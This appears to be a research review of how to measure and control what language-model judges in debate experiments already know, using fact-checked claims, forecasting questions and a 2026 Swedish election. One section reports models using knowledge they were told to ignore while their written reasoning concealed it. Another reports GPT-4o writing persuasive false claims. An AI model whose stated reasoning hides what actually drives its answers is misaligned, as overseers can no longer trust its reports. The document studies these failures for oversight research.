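They asked GPT-4o-mini when each of 20 candidate events happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, and what specific facts it could recall. The model reported reliable knowledge of 12 events, with a confidence of 4 out of 5, and the researchers dropped them. Many of these were long-running topics with recent developments, such as climate change, Covid-19 and conspiracy theories about 5G. The model placed the other eight after its cutoff, recalled no specific facts about them and gave a confidence of 1 for each.

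The second stage covered 800 false claims about the eight remaining events. The model judged each claim and chose one of four bases for its verdict. The table shows how the model sorted all 800 claims and how many of each kind were among the 240 in the experiment.

| Basis the model reported | All false claims | Claims in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 | 108 |
| General knowledge that refutes the claim | 370 | 122 |
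| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 | 9 |
| Recall of specific facts | 1 | 1 |

After the researchers removed every event the model labeled as known, it still labeled 46% of the false claims as refutable from general knowledge. It had no basis for judging 55% to 63% of the claims about the Paris Olympics, the Baltimore bridge, Project 2025 (a conservative plan for the US government) and Iran's missile attack on Israel. For the Davos meeting, the figure was only 17%, because conspiracy theories about the World Economic Forum are much older than the 2024 meeting. An experimenter who screened only the events would have treated all eight as equally unknown.

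### What background knowledge can rule out

Without any briefing, GPT-4o-mini gave the 40 true claims a mean rating of 4.03. It gave the false no-basis claims a mean of 3.75, a gap of 0.28 points, and the false general-knowledge claims a mean of about 2.76, a gap of 1.27 points. Both gaps use the same true claims, so the difference between them comes entirely from the false ones.

Guo and colleagues give the example that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips. Suppose a judge must assess the claim that delegates received microchip implants at the 2024 meeting. Its training data doesn't cover that meeting, but it does cover earlier meetings and the organisation's work. The claim can be true only if the organisation has departed sharply from its past behaviour, so the judge can reject it without information about the 2024 meeting.

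This reasoning works much better for rejecting claims than for confirming them. Background knowledge makes it plausible that 60 heads of state went to Davos, but 40 would be just as plausible. The mean rating of the true claims was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, as expected from a judge that finds them possible but cannot verify them. Real events can also be surprising. A cautious judge might reasonably have suspected exaggeration in the true claim that Israel and its allies intercepted about 99% of the projectiles Iran launched in April 2024.

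The contrast between 0.28 and 1.27 is partly circular, because the same model sorted the claims by whether it could refute them and then rated their believability. Lower ratings for the claims it could refute were therefore expected. The labels do predict the model's ratings, though, which makes them useful for choosing questions. The no-basis claims are better for debates, because a debater assigned a claim that the judge can refute from general knowledge starts at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of the arguments.

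GPT-4o-mini's ranking score was 60% even on the no-basis claims, so a judge can report having no basis for judging a claim and still do somewhat better than guessing.

### Teaching the judge about persuasion

Part of that advantage may come from the wording of the claims. Guo and colleagues studied how much a judge can learn from wording by analysing 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, most of them false or misleading, and sorting the persuasion tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%.

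One briefing told the judge how common each group was and which groups tended to occur together. It also asked the judge to name the tactics in a claim before rating it. Another was a short reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false. The full briefing combined these two. A fourth, the accuracy prompt, only asked the judge to consider whether the claim was accurate.

Across all 280 claims, the full briefing widened GPT-4o-mini's gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points. The tactics alone widened it to 1.61 and the reminder alone to 1.00, while the accuracy prompt left it at 0.77. The next table adds a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compares the 40 true claims with only the false claims for which each judge reported no basis.

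| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: true / false rating | GPT-4o-mini: ranking score | Gemini: true / false rating | Gemini: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 / 3.75 | 60% | 5.26 / 4.38 | 68% |
| Accuracy prompt | 3.89 / 3.65 | 59% | 5.11 / 3.95 | 70% |
| Reminder only | 4.19 / 3.78 | 63% | 5.45 / 4.17 | 74% |
| Tactics only | 4.20 / 2.90 | 77% | 4.82 / 4.38 | 60% |
| Full briefing | 4.69 / 3.03 | 78% | 5.40 / 3.44 | 81% |

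The briefing contained no facts about the eight events, yet it raised GPT-4o-mini's ranking score on the no-basis claims from 60% to 78%. The model must have made better use of the wording or of its existing knowledge. Some of the gain may have come from the extra step of naming the tactics, which gave the model a chance to think about each claim before rating it. The accuracy prompt had no such step.

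In debate experiments, no-context accuracy therefore depends on the prompt as well as on what the judge knows. If an experimenter measures it with a plain prompt but tells the judge during the debate to watch for manipulation, some of the improvement may come from the warning rather than the debate. Using the same instructions in both tests avoids this problem.

People responded much less to the briefing. In an experiment with 749 US adults, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. The increase was 0.42 points on claims about topics the participants had found unfamiliar and 0.04 on familiar ones. The experiment ran in July 2026, so the participants, unlike the model, could have followed all of these events in the news. Still, a model judge that stands in for a person may be much more sensitive to advice about wording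 than the person would be.

A dishonest writer can use the same knowledge. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims about all 20 candidate events, giving it increasing amounts of information about the tactics. With more information, the mean believability of its claims to an unbriefed judge rose from 2.68 to 2.94. With the full briefing, the judge rated the most persuasive set at about 2.36, lower than the unbriefed judge had rated claims written without guidance. The test included no true claims, so it cannot show whether the judge had become more discerning or only more suspicious.

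### Who wrote the false claims

The large effect of the briefing may be partly due to how the researchers made the claims. They used five versions of the writing prompt, and the four that gave GPT-4o information about persuasion tactics produced 192 of the 240 false claims. The judge's briefing was based on the same analysis of tactics, so the judge was learning to recognise the method behind most of the false claims. The true claims were mostly plain statements of dates, places and figures. A false claim written just as plainly, such as a wrong figure for the number of sessions at Davos, would give the judge much less to recognise.

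The judge also seems to associate machine writing with falsehood. In another test, GPT-4o-mini rated the 2,000 machine-written claims and 778 claims that fact-checkers had found in circulation. It gave the circulating claims a mean believability of 3.13, higher than any set of machine-written ones, and rated them less likely to be machine-written. Across 5.7 million ratings, claims rated more likely to be AI-written were generally rated less believable (a correlation of −0.78). The apparent authorship may not have caused the disbelief, since an odd claim might seem both false and artificial. But most fact-checked claims are false, so the model probably rated human falsehoods as more believable than GPT-4o's. If people had written the false claims, the gap of 0.28 points on no-basis claims might have been even smaller.

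Earlier work on fake-news detectors found a similar bias. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which detectors caught machine-written fake news more easily than human-written fake news, and also rejected real news that a language model had paraphrased. In another 2023 study, rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets reduced detectors' scores by up to 38%.

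Newer models may rely less on surface style. Lai asked four of them to judge real articles and found that GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of the hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a similar gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed almost none. Rewriting 50 entertainment stories in the style of hard news did not reduce the errors. DeepSeek's error rate stayed at 10%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. The models' written reasons often expressed distrust of celebrity journalism or called claims about private lives impossible to verify, so the subject may have mattered more than the style.

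Fifty stories are a small sample, and the models' verdicts were unstable. When Lai repeated the test on 249 real entertainment stories that DeepSeek had called fake, with the same prompt and a temperature of zero, 38% of the verdicts changed. The stories were also several years old, so the models' training data could have covered some of the events. The experiment shows that restyling a true report does not reliably make a model judge it true, but it did not test how easily a polished falsehood would pass as true when the judge's training data does not cover the event.

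*CANDY* (2025), a study of fact-checking in Chinese, comes closer to that case. When models explained their verdicts on breaking news, many imitated the tone and structure of news reports instead of getting the facts right. Their explanations also often included plausible-sounding misinformation from the claim. Rephrasing claims as questions reduced invented content, so an experimenter could ask a judge whether something happened instead of stating that it did.

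### Weaknesses in the screening

Both stages of the screening rely on the model's own account of its knowledge, which can be badly wrong even about simple matters. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the training cutoffs models state can differ from the measured ones by months or years.

The claims about Project 2025 raise a similar doubt. According to GPT-4o-mini's output, the project came after the model's cutoff and the model had no reliable knowledge of it. But at least three of the five true claims describe facts from before the cutoff: the Heritage Foundation established the project in 2022, Paul Dans was its first director, and it builds on a policy guide from 1981. The model may have learned little about the project, but the timing of these facts does not guarantee that.

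The second stage also covered only the false claims, so the researchers did not check what the model knew about the true ones. Some true claims could be predicted from plans. For example, the organisers of the Paris Olympics announced in 2021 that the opening parade would take place on the Seine, so a model could have learned this long before the ceremony. In a debate with two answers, a judge that recognises the true answer does not need to refute the false one, and screening only the false claims would not detect this.

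The problem can be large, as it is for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* page gives January 2025 as the model's cutoff. Of the 40 true claims, 34 concern facts that were public by 6 January 2025, when the US Congress certified the presidential election. The other six depend on later reports, five on the FBI's crime statistics for 2024 and one on an investigation of the Baltimore accident published in November 2025.

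Gemini applied the no-basis label to 105 of the 240 false claims and GPT-4o-mini applied it to 108, but Gemini should have applied it much less often if the label measured ignorance of the events. Guo and colleagues point out that the false claims had never circulated, so a model can have information about an event but none about an invented detail of it. The label therefore shows whether a model can refute a particular false claim, but gives little evidence of whether it has information about what happened.

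Gemini may have had some knowledge of the truth. Without a briefing, its gap on its own no-basis claims was 0.88 points, about three times GPT-4o-mini's. It might also be better at judging plausibility, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, its results do not replicate the experiment with an ignorant judge.

The results show that advice about style can do harm. When Gemini was told about the persuasion tactics without the reminder, it rated true claims lower and false claims the same as before, and its ranking score fell from 68% to 60%. Adding the reminder reversed this effect. GPT-4o-mini was not harmed in this way, so experimenters cannot assume that instructions tested on one judge will suit another.

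### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

Two studies from 2025 also compared models on real fact-checked claims from before and after their cutoffs, and they seem to disagree. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier et al., 2025) gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages and let them answer true or false or give no verdict. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai et al., 2025) tested seven models on claims from before 2024 and from 2025, and allowed them to answer "unknown". Both studies included GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023. The models had no search tool in these tests.

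| GPT-4o's result | Older claims | Newer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it gave a verdict (Saju and colleagues) | 72.6% | 80.5% |
| F1 score, averaged over true and false claims (Yang and colleagues) | 70.1 | 48.7 |
| Correlation between verdicts and the truth (Yang and colleagues) | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Share of "unknown" answers (Yang and colleagues) | 7.5% | 29.0% |

In the first study, GPT-4o did better on claims about events after its training cutoff than on earlier ones, and GPT-3.5's score rose even more, from 66.1% to 79.8%. In the second, GPT-4o's verdicts on newer claims were unrelated to whether the claims were true.

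Saju and colleagues suggest several explanations for the improvement. OpenAI may have updated the models with later data, a claim made after the cutoff may concern an earlier event, and the models may rely on plausibility and style. The last explanation would fit their finding that all five models were more accurate on claims phrased as opinions than on claims phrased as facts (78.8% versus 64.8% for GPT-4o).

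A simpler possible explanation is that most fact-checked claims are false. Saju and colleagues took their claims up to 2020 from an existing dataset and the later ones from fact-checks in ClaimReview, a shared format for publishing verdicts. Guo and colleagues also used ClaimReview and found that only 4.3% of the claims in their sample were rated true, while 76.3% were rated false and the rest were mixed or unclear. If 90% of a set of claims are false, a judge that has no information about them and randomly labels 90% of them false will be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Both sets of results could therefore come from a model that has no information about the events and tends to answer "false".

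This would not explain every model's results. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation fell only from 0.47 to 0.29, so it could still tell some true claims from false ones. Debate and consultancy experiments usually avoid the difficulty because they present right and wrong answers equally often.

To deal with claims about older events, Saju and colleagues collected 3,033 more claims from August 2024 to February 2025 and had GPT-4o identify those that required knowledge of events after a given model's cutoff. GPT-4o selected 1,970 for its own cutoff. This is another form of self-report, since GPT-4o had to identify which events fell outside its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 83.5% on these claims, slightly higher than its 81.7% on the others.

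That accuracy covers only the 917 of 1,970 claims on which GPT-4o gave a verdict. Of all the claims it had selected, GPT-4o judged 39% correctly and 8% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on 53%. A judge in a debate usually has to choose a side, so an experimenter cannot use the 83.5% as an estimate of GPT-4o's no-context accuracy. The model may have declined to judge the claims on which it would have had to guess.

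## Resolved forecasts: real ignorance and instructed ignorance

Fact-checked claims make awkward debate questions because most of them are false. An alternative is to use questions from forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where people estimate the chances of public events, and Polymarket, where they bet on them. Each question has a deadline and written rules for settling it. One question was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Once the outcome is clear, the site records the answer, which gives the experimenter both a verdict and a date.

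Nobody has to invent a false answer either, because "yes" and "no" were both possible when the question opened. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the predictions Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question had an average Brier score of about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. An experimenter can also look up the odds from before the outcome and drop questions on which nearly everyone expected the same answer, although earlier trends may still help a judge answer the rest.

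One drawback of resolved forecasts is that "no" is often the more common outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* describes a set of training documents about forecasting questions in which 83% of the reported outcomes were "no". An experimenter would therefore have to balance the two answers.

A more serious problem is the shortage of usable questions, because a comparison of several judges needs questions that resolved after all of their cutoffs. Instructed ignorance is appealing because years of archived questions would become usable again if a newer judge could disregard what it learned about their outcomes when instructed to.

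### Telling nine models to forget

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments between 2023 and 2025. Their nine models had stated cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025, and they split the questions the same way for every model. The 201 older questions had resolved before the earliest cutoff, so any of the models could have learned the outcomes in training. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so none of the models should have learned those outcomes.

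The prompt instructed the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when none of the outcomes had happened yet. If the models could follow this instruction, they should have forecast the older questions about as badly as the newer ones.

Li and colleagues measured this with the Brier score. Suppose a model gives an event an 80% chance. The score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. A model that gives ten events an 80% chance each, eight of which happen, averages 0.16. A model that remembers the outcomes can answer close to 0% or 100% every time and score almost zero.

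Without the instruction, the models scored far better on the older questions. The instruction made those scores worse, as intended, but closed only 48% of the gap. The remaining gap averaged 0.064 for six ordinary models and 0.086 for three reasoning models, which were trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. These figures imply original gaps of about 0.11 and 0.17, so the models had also known a good deal about the business outcomes. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because the training data covers them so heavily. Experimenters would most like to use the instruction on such events, because they are an obvious source of debate questions, but it is least reliable there.

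Closing half of the gap may sound like a partial success, but even a faint memory can improve a Brier score considerably. Suppose an ignorant model would give an event a 50% chance, and the event happened. Its score would be 0.25. If a trace of memory raises the forecast to 65%, the score falls to about 0.12, which is already half of the improvement that perfect recall would bring. In general, if memory moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, the model gains this share of the full benefit:

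1 − (1 − *w*)²

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* derives this formula and tests it with planted facts. Two copies of a Qwen model received the same extra training documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document with the outcome improved the score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the gains fairly well but overestimated them on the hardest questions.

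### Reasoning that looks ignorant

A judge's reasoning may not reveal that it is using knowledge it was told to ignore. Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step under the same instruction, and had GPT-4o check the reasoning on older questions for references to anything after the instructed date. GPT-4o found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' texts and 98.2% of the other models'. The gaps in the scores were still 0.097 and 0.067 respectively, slightly larger than without step-by-step reasoning.

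Some violations were obvious. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and stated that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession. Other cases cannot be settled from the text. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024, a Gemini model reasoned that ceasefires within a year are rare and suggested a starting estimate of 10–20%, but its final forecast was 4%. The lower figure may reflect training data showing that the war continued, or it may be a sensible adjustment.

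Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, teaches reasoning models to build arguments that look acceptable for outcomes they already know. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and three models are too few to show that reasoning training caused the larger gap. Whatever the cause, written reasons that never mention a later fact are poor evidence that the judge didn't know it.

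### Whether later questions are simply harder

The models might have done worse on the newer questions because those questions were harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's stated cutoff is September 2024, so it could not have learned the outcomes. DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff is around the end of that year, so it could have learned many of them.

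| Model | Brier score, late 2024 | Brier score, questions after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.1 scored about the same on both sets, so easy questions probably don't explain why DeepSeek did much better on the late-2024 set, which it could have learned about. DeepSeek scored slightly worse than GPT-5.1 when neither model could know the outcome, so it was not the better forecaster in general. A model that always gave the same probability to the correct answer would need to give it 55% to score 0.204 and 63% to score 0.136.

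The human forecasts also suggest that the two main groups of questions were about equally difficult. People scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The models' gap of 0.13 is nearly twice the gap reported for the instructed models, so these averages probably come from the test without the instruction. Either way, the models' scores differed between the two groups much more than people's did.

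None of this proves that DeepSeek remembered the outcomes. Its training data could also have included polls and news from the weeks before each outcome, which GPT-5.1 lacked. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* shows how much such recent background can matter. It tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so they could not have memorised the answers. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions, by up to 0.061, which is almost as large as DeepSeek's 0.068 advantage over GPT-5.1.

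The difference between remembering an outcome and knowing the recent background is essential when measuring forecasting skill, but it matters less for instructed ignorance, because the prompt rules out both. A model told to answer as if it knows nothing after January 2023 should use neither a poll from October 2024 nor the election result.

A different confound affects the 52% figure. The older questions resolved in 2023 or early 2024, within about 16 months of the instructed date, while the newer ones mostly resolved two years or more after it. The older questions would therefore be easier even for a model that forgot perfectly. For example, Finland and Sweden had applied to join NATO in May 2022, so a forecaster with no later information would have expected a new member in 2023. Knowledge from 2022 helps much less with the question of whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a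 US-led agreement on space exploration, in June 2025.

The human forecasts cannot be used to correct for this, because people made them with the news available when each question opened. The late-2024 comparison avoids the problem because both models answered the same questions with the same instructed date, so it is the stronger evidence that the instruction failed. The exact size of the failure remains uncertain, and setting the instructed date at a fixed interval before each outcome would give a better estimate.

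Li and colleagues also made a small error in the other direction by counting the question about Israel and Lebanon as newer, although its deadline was 1 January 2025 and some of the models had cutoffs in that month. One model's reasoning included a report from 25 November 2024 that a deal was close. Mistakes like this give the models an advantage on the newer questions and make the gap look smaller than it is.

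### Better prompts and special training

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether two carefully worded prompts could make three models forget more completely. On direct questions about a fact that had changed, such as who the US president was, the models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. They gave an earlier meaning of a word, such as "TikTok" before the video app, about 70% of the time.

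The models did much worse when a later event had affected the answer without appearing in the question. A model that is supposed to know nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened. On questions like this, the models gave the earlier answer only 19.2% of the time. Many forecasting questions also omit the events that led to the outcome.

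Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues found larger gaps in reasoning models, but their test measured something different. In the Olympics example, a model can succeed by remembering that the Games took place in 2021 and working out that the expected answer is 2020. A model passed Li and colleagues' test only if its probabilities were no more accurate than those of a model that didn't know the outcome.

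In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the model restate its cutoff, recall a relevant fact from before that date, and then answer. On the indirect questions, the two short added steps raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because it led the model to recall later facts.

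These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same basic prompt and a looser measure, GPT-4o changed its answer on 57% of the indirect questions in Asai and colleagues' test but only 14% of those in the 2025 test. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without the prompt.

They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with instructed dates up to nine years before the event. The added steps raised the success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, the correct answer under the instruction was always "no", so anything that made the model say "no" more often would have improved its score.

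Special training gave the best results. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on critiques, written by GPT-5.4, that explained whether an answer used information from after a given date. They then asked the models for the dates of unexpected events that happened 1, 14 or 30 days after the instructed cutoff. The smaller model gave the correct date 76.75% of the time before training and 0.75% afterwards. The larger model's rate fell from 69.80% to 5.80%. GPT-5.4, without this training, gave the correct date 22.25% of the time.

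In this test, "I don't know" counted as a success, and the prompt suggested it as an answer. The models could therefore pass by withholding what they knew. A second test, which required them to write several factual claims about a topic, was harder to pass this way. The share of claims that used later information fell much less in that test, from 21.8% to 14.0% for the smaller model and from 23.3% to 11.8% for the larger one. Ding and colleagues distinguish between memorising a fact and revealing it, and their method aims to prevent only the revealing.

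A debate judge that has to pick a side cannot simply withhold the fact. *Forecasting With LLMs* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) shows what a model may do instead. Merchant and Levy identified patterns of internal activity associated with reasoning from an earlier date. They then tested the effect of strengthening these patterns while the model answered which firms Microsoft might buy, as of January 2021. The model named Activision Blizzard, whose purchase Microsoft announced a year later, in three of eight answers with the patterns strengthened and seven of eight without.

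In one of the altered answers, the model's reasoning included the Activision deal, a note that nobody could have known about it yet, and the sentence "So I am simulating the prediction." Next came Microsoft's failed attempt to buy Discord, and the model ranked Discord first. The later facts still influenced the answer, but now they led to a wrong prediction.

A judge that reasoned like this could reject the correct side of a debate because it knew that side was correct. Its no-context accuracy might then fall below that of a judge that guessed, and a debate that reversed the effect would seem more helpful than it was. On prediction-market questions, which are closer to the choice a judge faces, the same intervention did not reliably change the models' answers. Merchant and Levy suspect that a model may have no record of what people expected at the time, so suppressing the real outcome does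 not restore the earlier expectation.

None of these methods has produced real ignorance. They can make a model less likely to reveal later facts, but nobody has shown that a judge treated this way responds to arguments as an uninformed judge would. *DatedGPT* (2026) instead trains models from scratch only on text up to a chosen date. A model with a 2020 cutoff became steadily worse at predicting text dated after that year, as expected of a model that had never seen it. But Merchant and Levy point out that such models are much smaller and less thoroughly trained than the leading ones. Using a judge that knows less about events but also reads arguments poorly would mix the effects of an information gap with those of a capability gap.

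### Giving each model different evidence

An experimenter who wants a capable but ignorant judge therefore still needs questions about events after its cutoff, and must decide which models receive the facts. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested one way of distributing those facts, using 375 Polymarket questions with up to 30 short documents each. The questions resolved in September 2025 or later, after the stated cutoffs of all the models.

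Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini worked on each question. All three received the half of the documents that best matched the question's wording, and the researchers divided the rest among them. Each copy gave a probability and its reasons, read those of the other two, and then forecast again. The researchers combined the final forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to those further from 50%.

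| Arrangement | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no documents | 0.201 | 66.7% |
| One model, all documents | 0.216 | 69.9% |
| Three models, some private documents, no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Three models, some private documents, exchanging forecasts only | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| Three models, some private documents, exchanging forecasts and reasons | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Three models, all documents shared, exchanging forecasts and reasons | 0.193 | 75.7% |

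Exchanging reasons made the largest difference. When the models saw only each other's probabilities, discussion did not help, because they could not learn from a probability what was in a private document. The benefit of keeping some documents private is less certain. The difference between 0.178 and 0.193 is small, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.189 when Li, Tao and colleagues ran the full procedure three times.

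Without documents, the model's accuracy was 66.7%, well above chance, even though every outcome came after its cutoff. This is a reason for caution in reusing these questions. The model may have benefited from a surplus of "no" answers or from earlier trends. Some of the documents also reported the outcome, which leaks the answer if the judge can read them.

One question was whether investors had committed more than $1.8 billion to the public sale of MegaETH, a cryptocurrency project. One copy of the model had read reports of huge demand and gave this an 86% chance. The other two had a document with the actual figure, $1.39 billion, and gave 12% and 3%. After reading their reasons, the first copy lowered its forecast to 11%. A single model that received all the documents had given 95%, apparently because it put more weight on the many reports of huge demand than on the one exact figure.

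In this cooperative discussion, all three copies were trying to be right, none had to defend an assigned answer, and a formula took the place of a judge. The same material could also work well in a debate. The debater arguing for the wrong answer could receive the genuine reports of huge demand, and its opponent could receive the document with the figure. Neither side would need a forged article. The judge would see only the arguments and quotations, and would have to recognise that only the exact figure answers the question.

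The judge would also need the question's full rules. Another question was whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November. All three copies had read about the strikes of June 2025 and gave "yes" a 98% chance, which rose above 99% after they compared reasons. The market resolved to "no", probably because its rules did not count the June strikes. The prompt included the question and the documents but not the rules, so the copies could not find out from each other whether those strikes counted.

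## Elections: how much earlier trends give away

Elections are an obvious source of post-cutoff questions because they have fixed dates and official results. They also follow years of published polls, so a judge trained on those polls may be able to infer the result from the trend. How often this works depends on the question.

### Sweden's election of September 2026

OpenAI gives a cutoff of 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2, one of the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Sweden elected a new parliament just over a year later, on 13 September 2026. Before the cutoff, Statistics Sweden's *Party Preference Survey in May 2025* (2025) asked 4,595 people how they would vote in an election held within days. The agency repeated the survey a year later, in *Partisympatiundersökningen maj 2026* (2026), too late for the results to be in GPT-5.2's training data.

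The table compares both polls with the 2022 election and the 2026 count in IEP Berlin's *Wahlmonitor* (2026), which covers 94% of voting districts. The figures are percentages of the vote, and the last row gives the average distance from the 2026 count.

| Party | 2022 election | Poll, May 2025 | Poll, May 2026 | 2026 election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 30.3 | 36.2 | 33.9 | 28.1 |
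| Moderates | 19.1 | 18.3 | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Sweden Democrats | 20.5 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| Left Party | 6.7 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Centre Party | 6.7 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Christian Democrats | 5.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Greens | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Liberals | 4.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Average error | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | |

These figures show what GPT-5.2 could have inferred. Only a no-context test would show what it does infer.

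The easiest question is which party would come first. In May 2025 the Social Democrats led the Moderates by 17.9 points. The lead had shrunk to 8.2 points by the election, but the Social Democrats still came first. A judge could be far off about each party's support and still answer correctly, so the knowledge gap is very small.

The majority is a little harder to predict. The Social Democrats, Left Party, Greens and Centre Party had 55.3% between them in the 2025 poll. The Christian Democrats and Liberals were below the 4% a party normally needs to enter parliament, so they would have won no seats. The other six parties had 91.6%, which would have given the left-leaning four about 211 of the 349 seats (55.3 ÷ 91.6 × 349). They won 176, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Den nya riksdagen efter valet* (2026). A judge relying on the poll would have picked the right side, but would have been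 wrong if two of those seats had gone to the other side.

The vote share is a larger knowledge gap. The 2025 poll overestimated the Social Democrats by 8.1 points, although its stated margin of error was 1.2 points. That margin covers sampling error, not what voters might do more than a year later. The 2022 result was a better guide than either poll, but a judge would have had no obvious reason to prefer it.

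The polls were also wrong about whether the Liberals would stay in parliament. Most forecasts had them falling below 4%, and a judge with a cutoff in mid-2026 would probably have made the same mistake. An exit poll found that about 42% of the Liberals' voters had chosen the Moderates in 2022. IEP Berlin interprets this as tactical voting to preserve the governing alliance.

The new cabinet was the hardest to predict because it also depended on negotiations after the vote. The election result favoured the Social Democratic leader, Magdalena Andersson, and four days after the vote McElroy (2026) reported in *Sweden's left bloc wins power after divisive election* that she was returning as prime minister. Cole (2026) also describes her as the favourite in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*. But her side could not agree on a government, and the Centre Party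 joined the incumbent, Ulf Kristersson of the Moderates. Parliament confirmed him on 30 November.

Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026) names six members of the cabinet, including Kristersson. A judge that relied on the polls would have predicted a cabinet led by Andersson and probably missed all six. A judge that predicted no changes to the cabinet would have been right about the prime minister and the ministers of finance, defence and education, but would have missed Ebba Busch's move to the foreign ministry and the appointment of Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist as deputy prime minister and business minister. The Centre Party nominated Thand Ringqvist as its leader only in autumn 2025, according to Verian's *Väljarbarometer november 2025* (2025), so a judge with an August cutoff would have had little reason to predict her appointment.

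Each further step in such a prediction reduces the chance of a right answer. Suppose a judge is 95% sure which side will win and gives that side a 75% chance of forming the government if it wins. If that side forms the government, the judge's guess for a particular ministry has a 30% chance of being right. The chance of getting all three right is 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.30, or about 21%.

### What happens when only the upsets remain

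An experimenter might try to solve the problem by choosing elections with surprising results. Suppose the favourite in the polls won 80 of 100 two-candidate elections. The table shows how two simple rules would score on three selections from this set. The last column shows the Brier score of a judge that always gives the favourite an 80% chance.

| Elections kept | Number | Always pick the favourite | Always pick the underdog | Brier score |
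|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Upsets only | 20 | 0% | 100% | 0.64 |
| Upsets and 20 favourites' wins | 40 | 50% | 50% | 0.34 |

On the full set, a judge that always picks the favourite scores 80% without any evidence, so even a perfect debate can add only 20 percentage points. The judge also starts with many more right answers than wrong ones, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Carro and colleagues' experiment, so a debate could spoil more answers than it could correct.

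The polls still give away the answers even if the experimenter keeps only the 20 upsets. The favourite lost every time, so anyone who knows how the questions were chosen can pick the underdog and score 100%. Even if the judge doesn't know, any procedure that makes it doubt its first answer will raise its score, including one that would make it abandon right answers just as readily. The experiment cannot detect that harm, because none of the judge's first answers are right.

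Adding 20 of the favourites' wins fixes this. Both rules now score 50%, and the experimenter can see whether a debate changes right answers as well as wrong ones. But it discards the other 60 elections and makes the judge's confidence misleading. In the full set, the judge gave favourites an 80% chance and they won 80% of the time, so it was well calibrated. In the smaller set, it still gives them 80%, but they win only half the time. Because of this selection, its Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

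A judge that starts with odds of four to one on the favourite also needs strong evidence before it accepts an upset. This caution is sensible for elections in general but reduces accuracy when half the results are upsets. The experimenter could tell the judge what proportion are upsets, or count each favourite's win four times when calculating the scores. The second method restores the Brier score of 0.16, but it also restores the 80% baseline.

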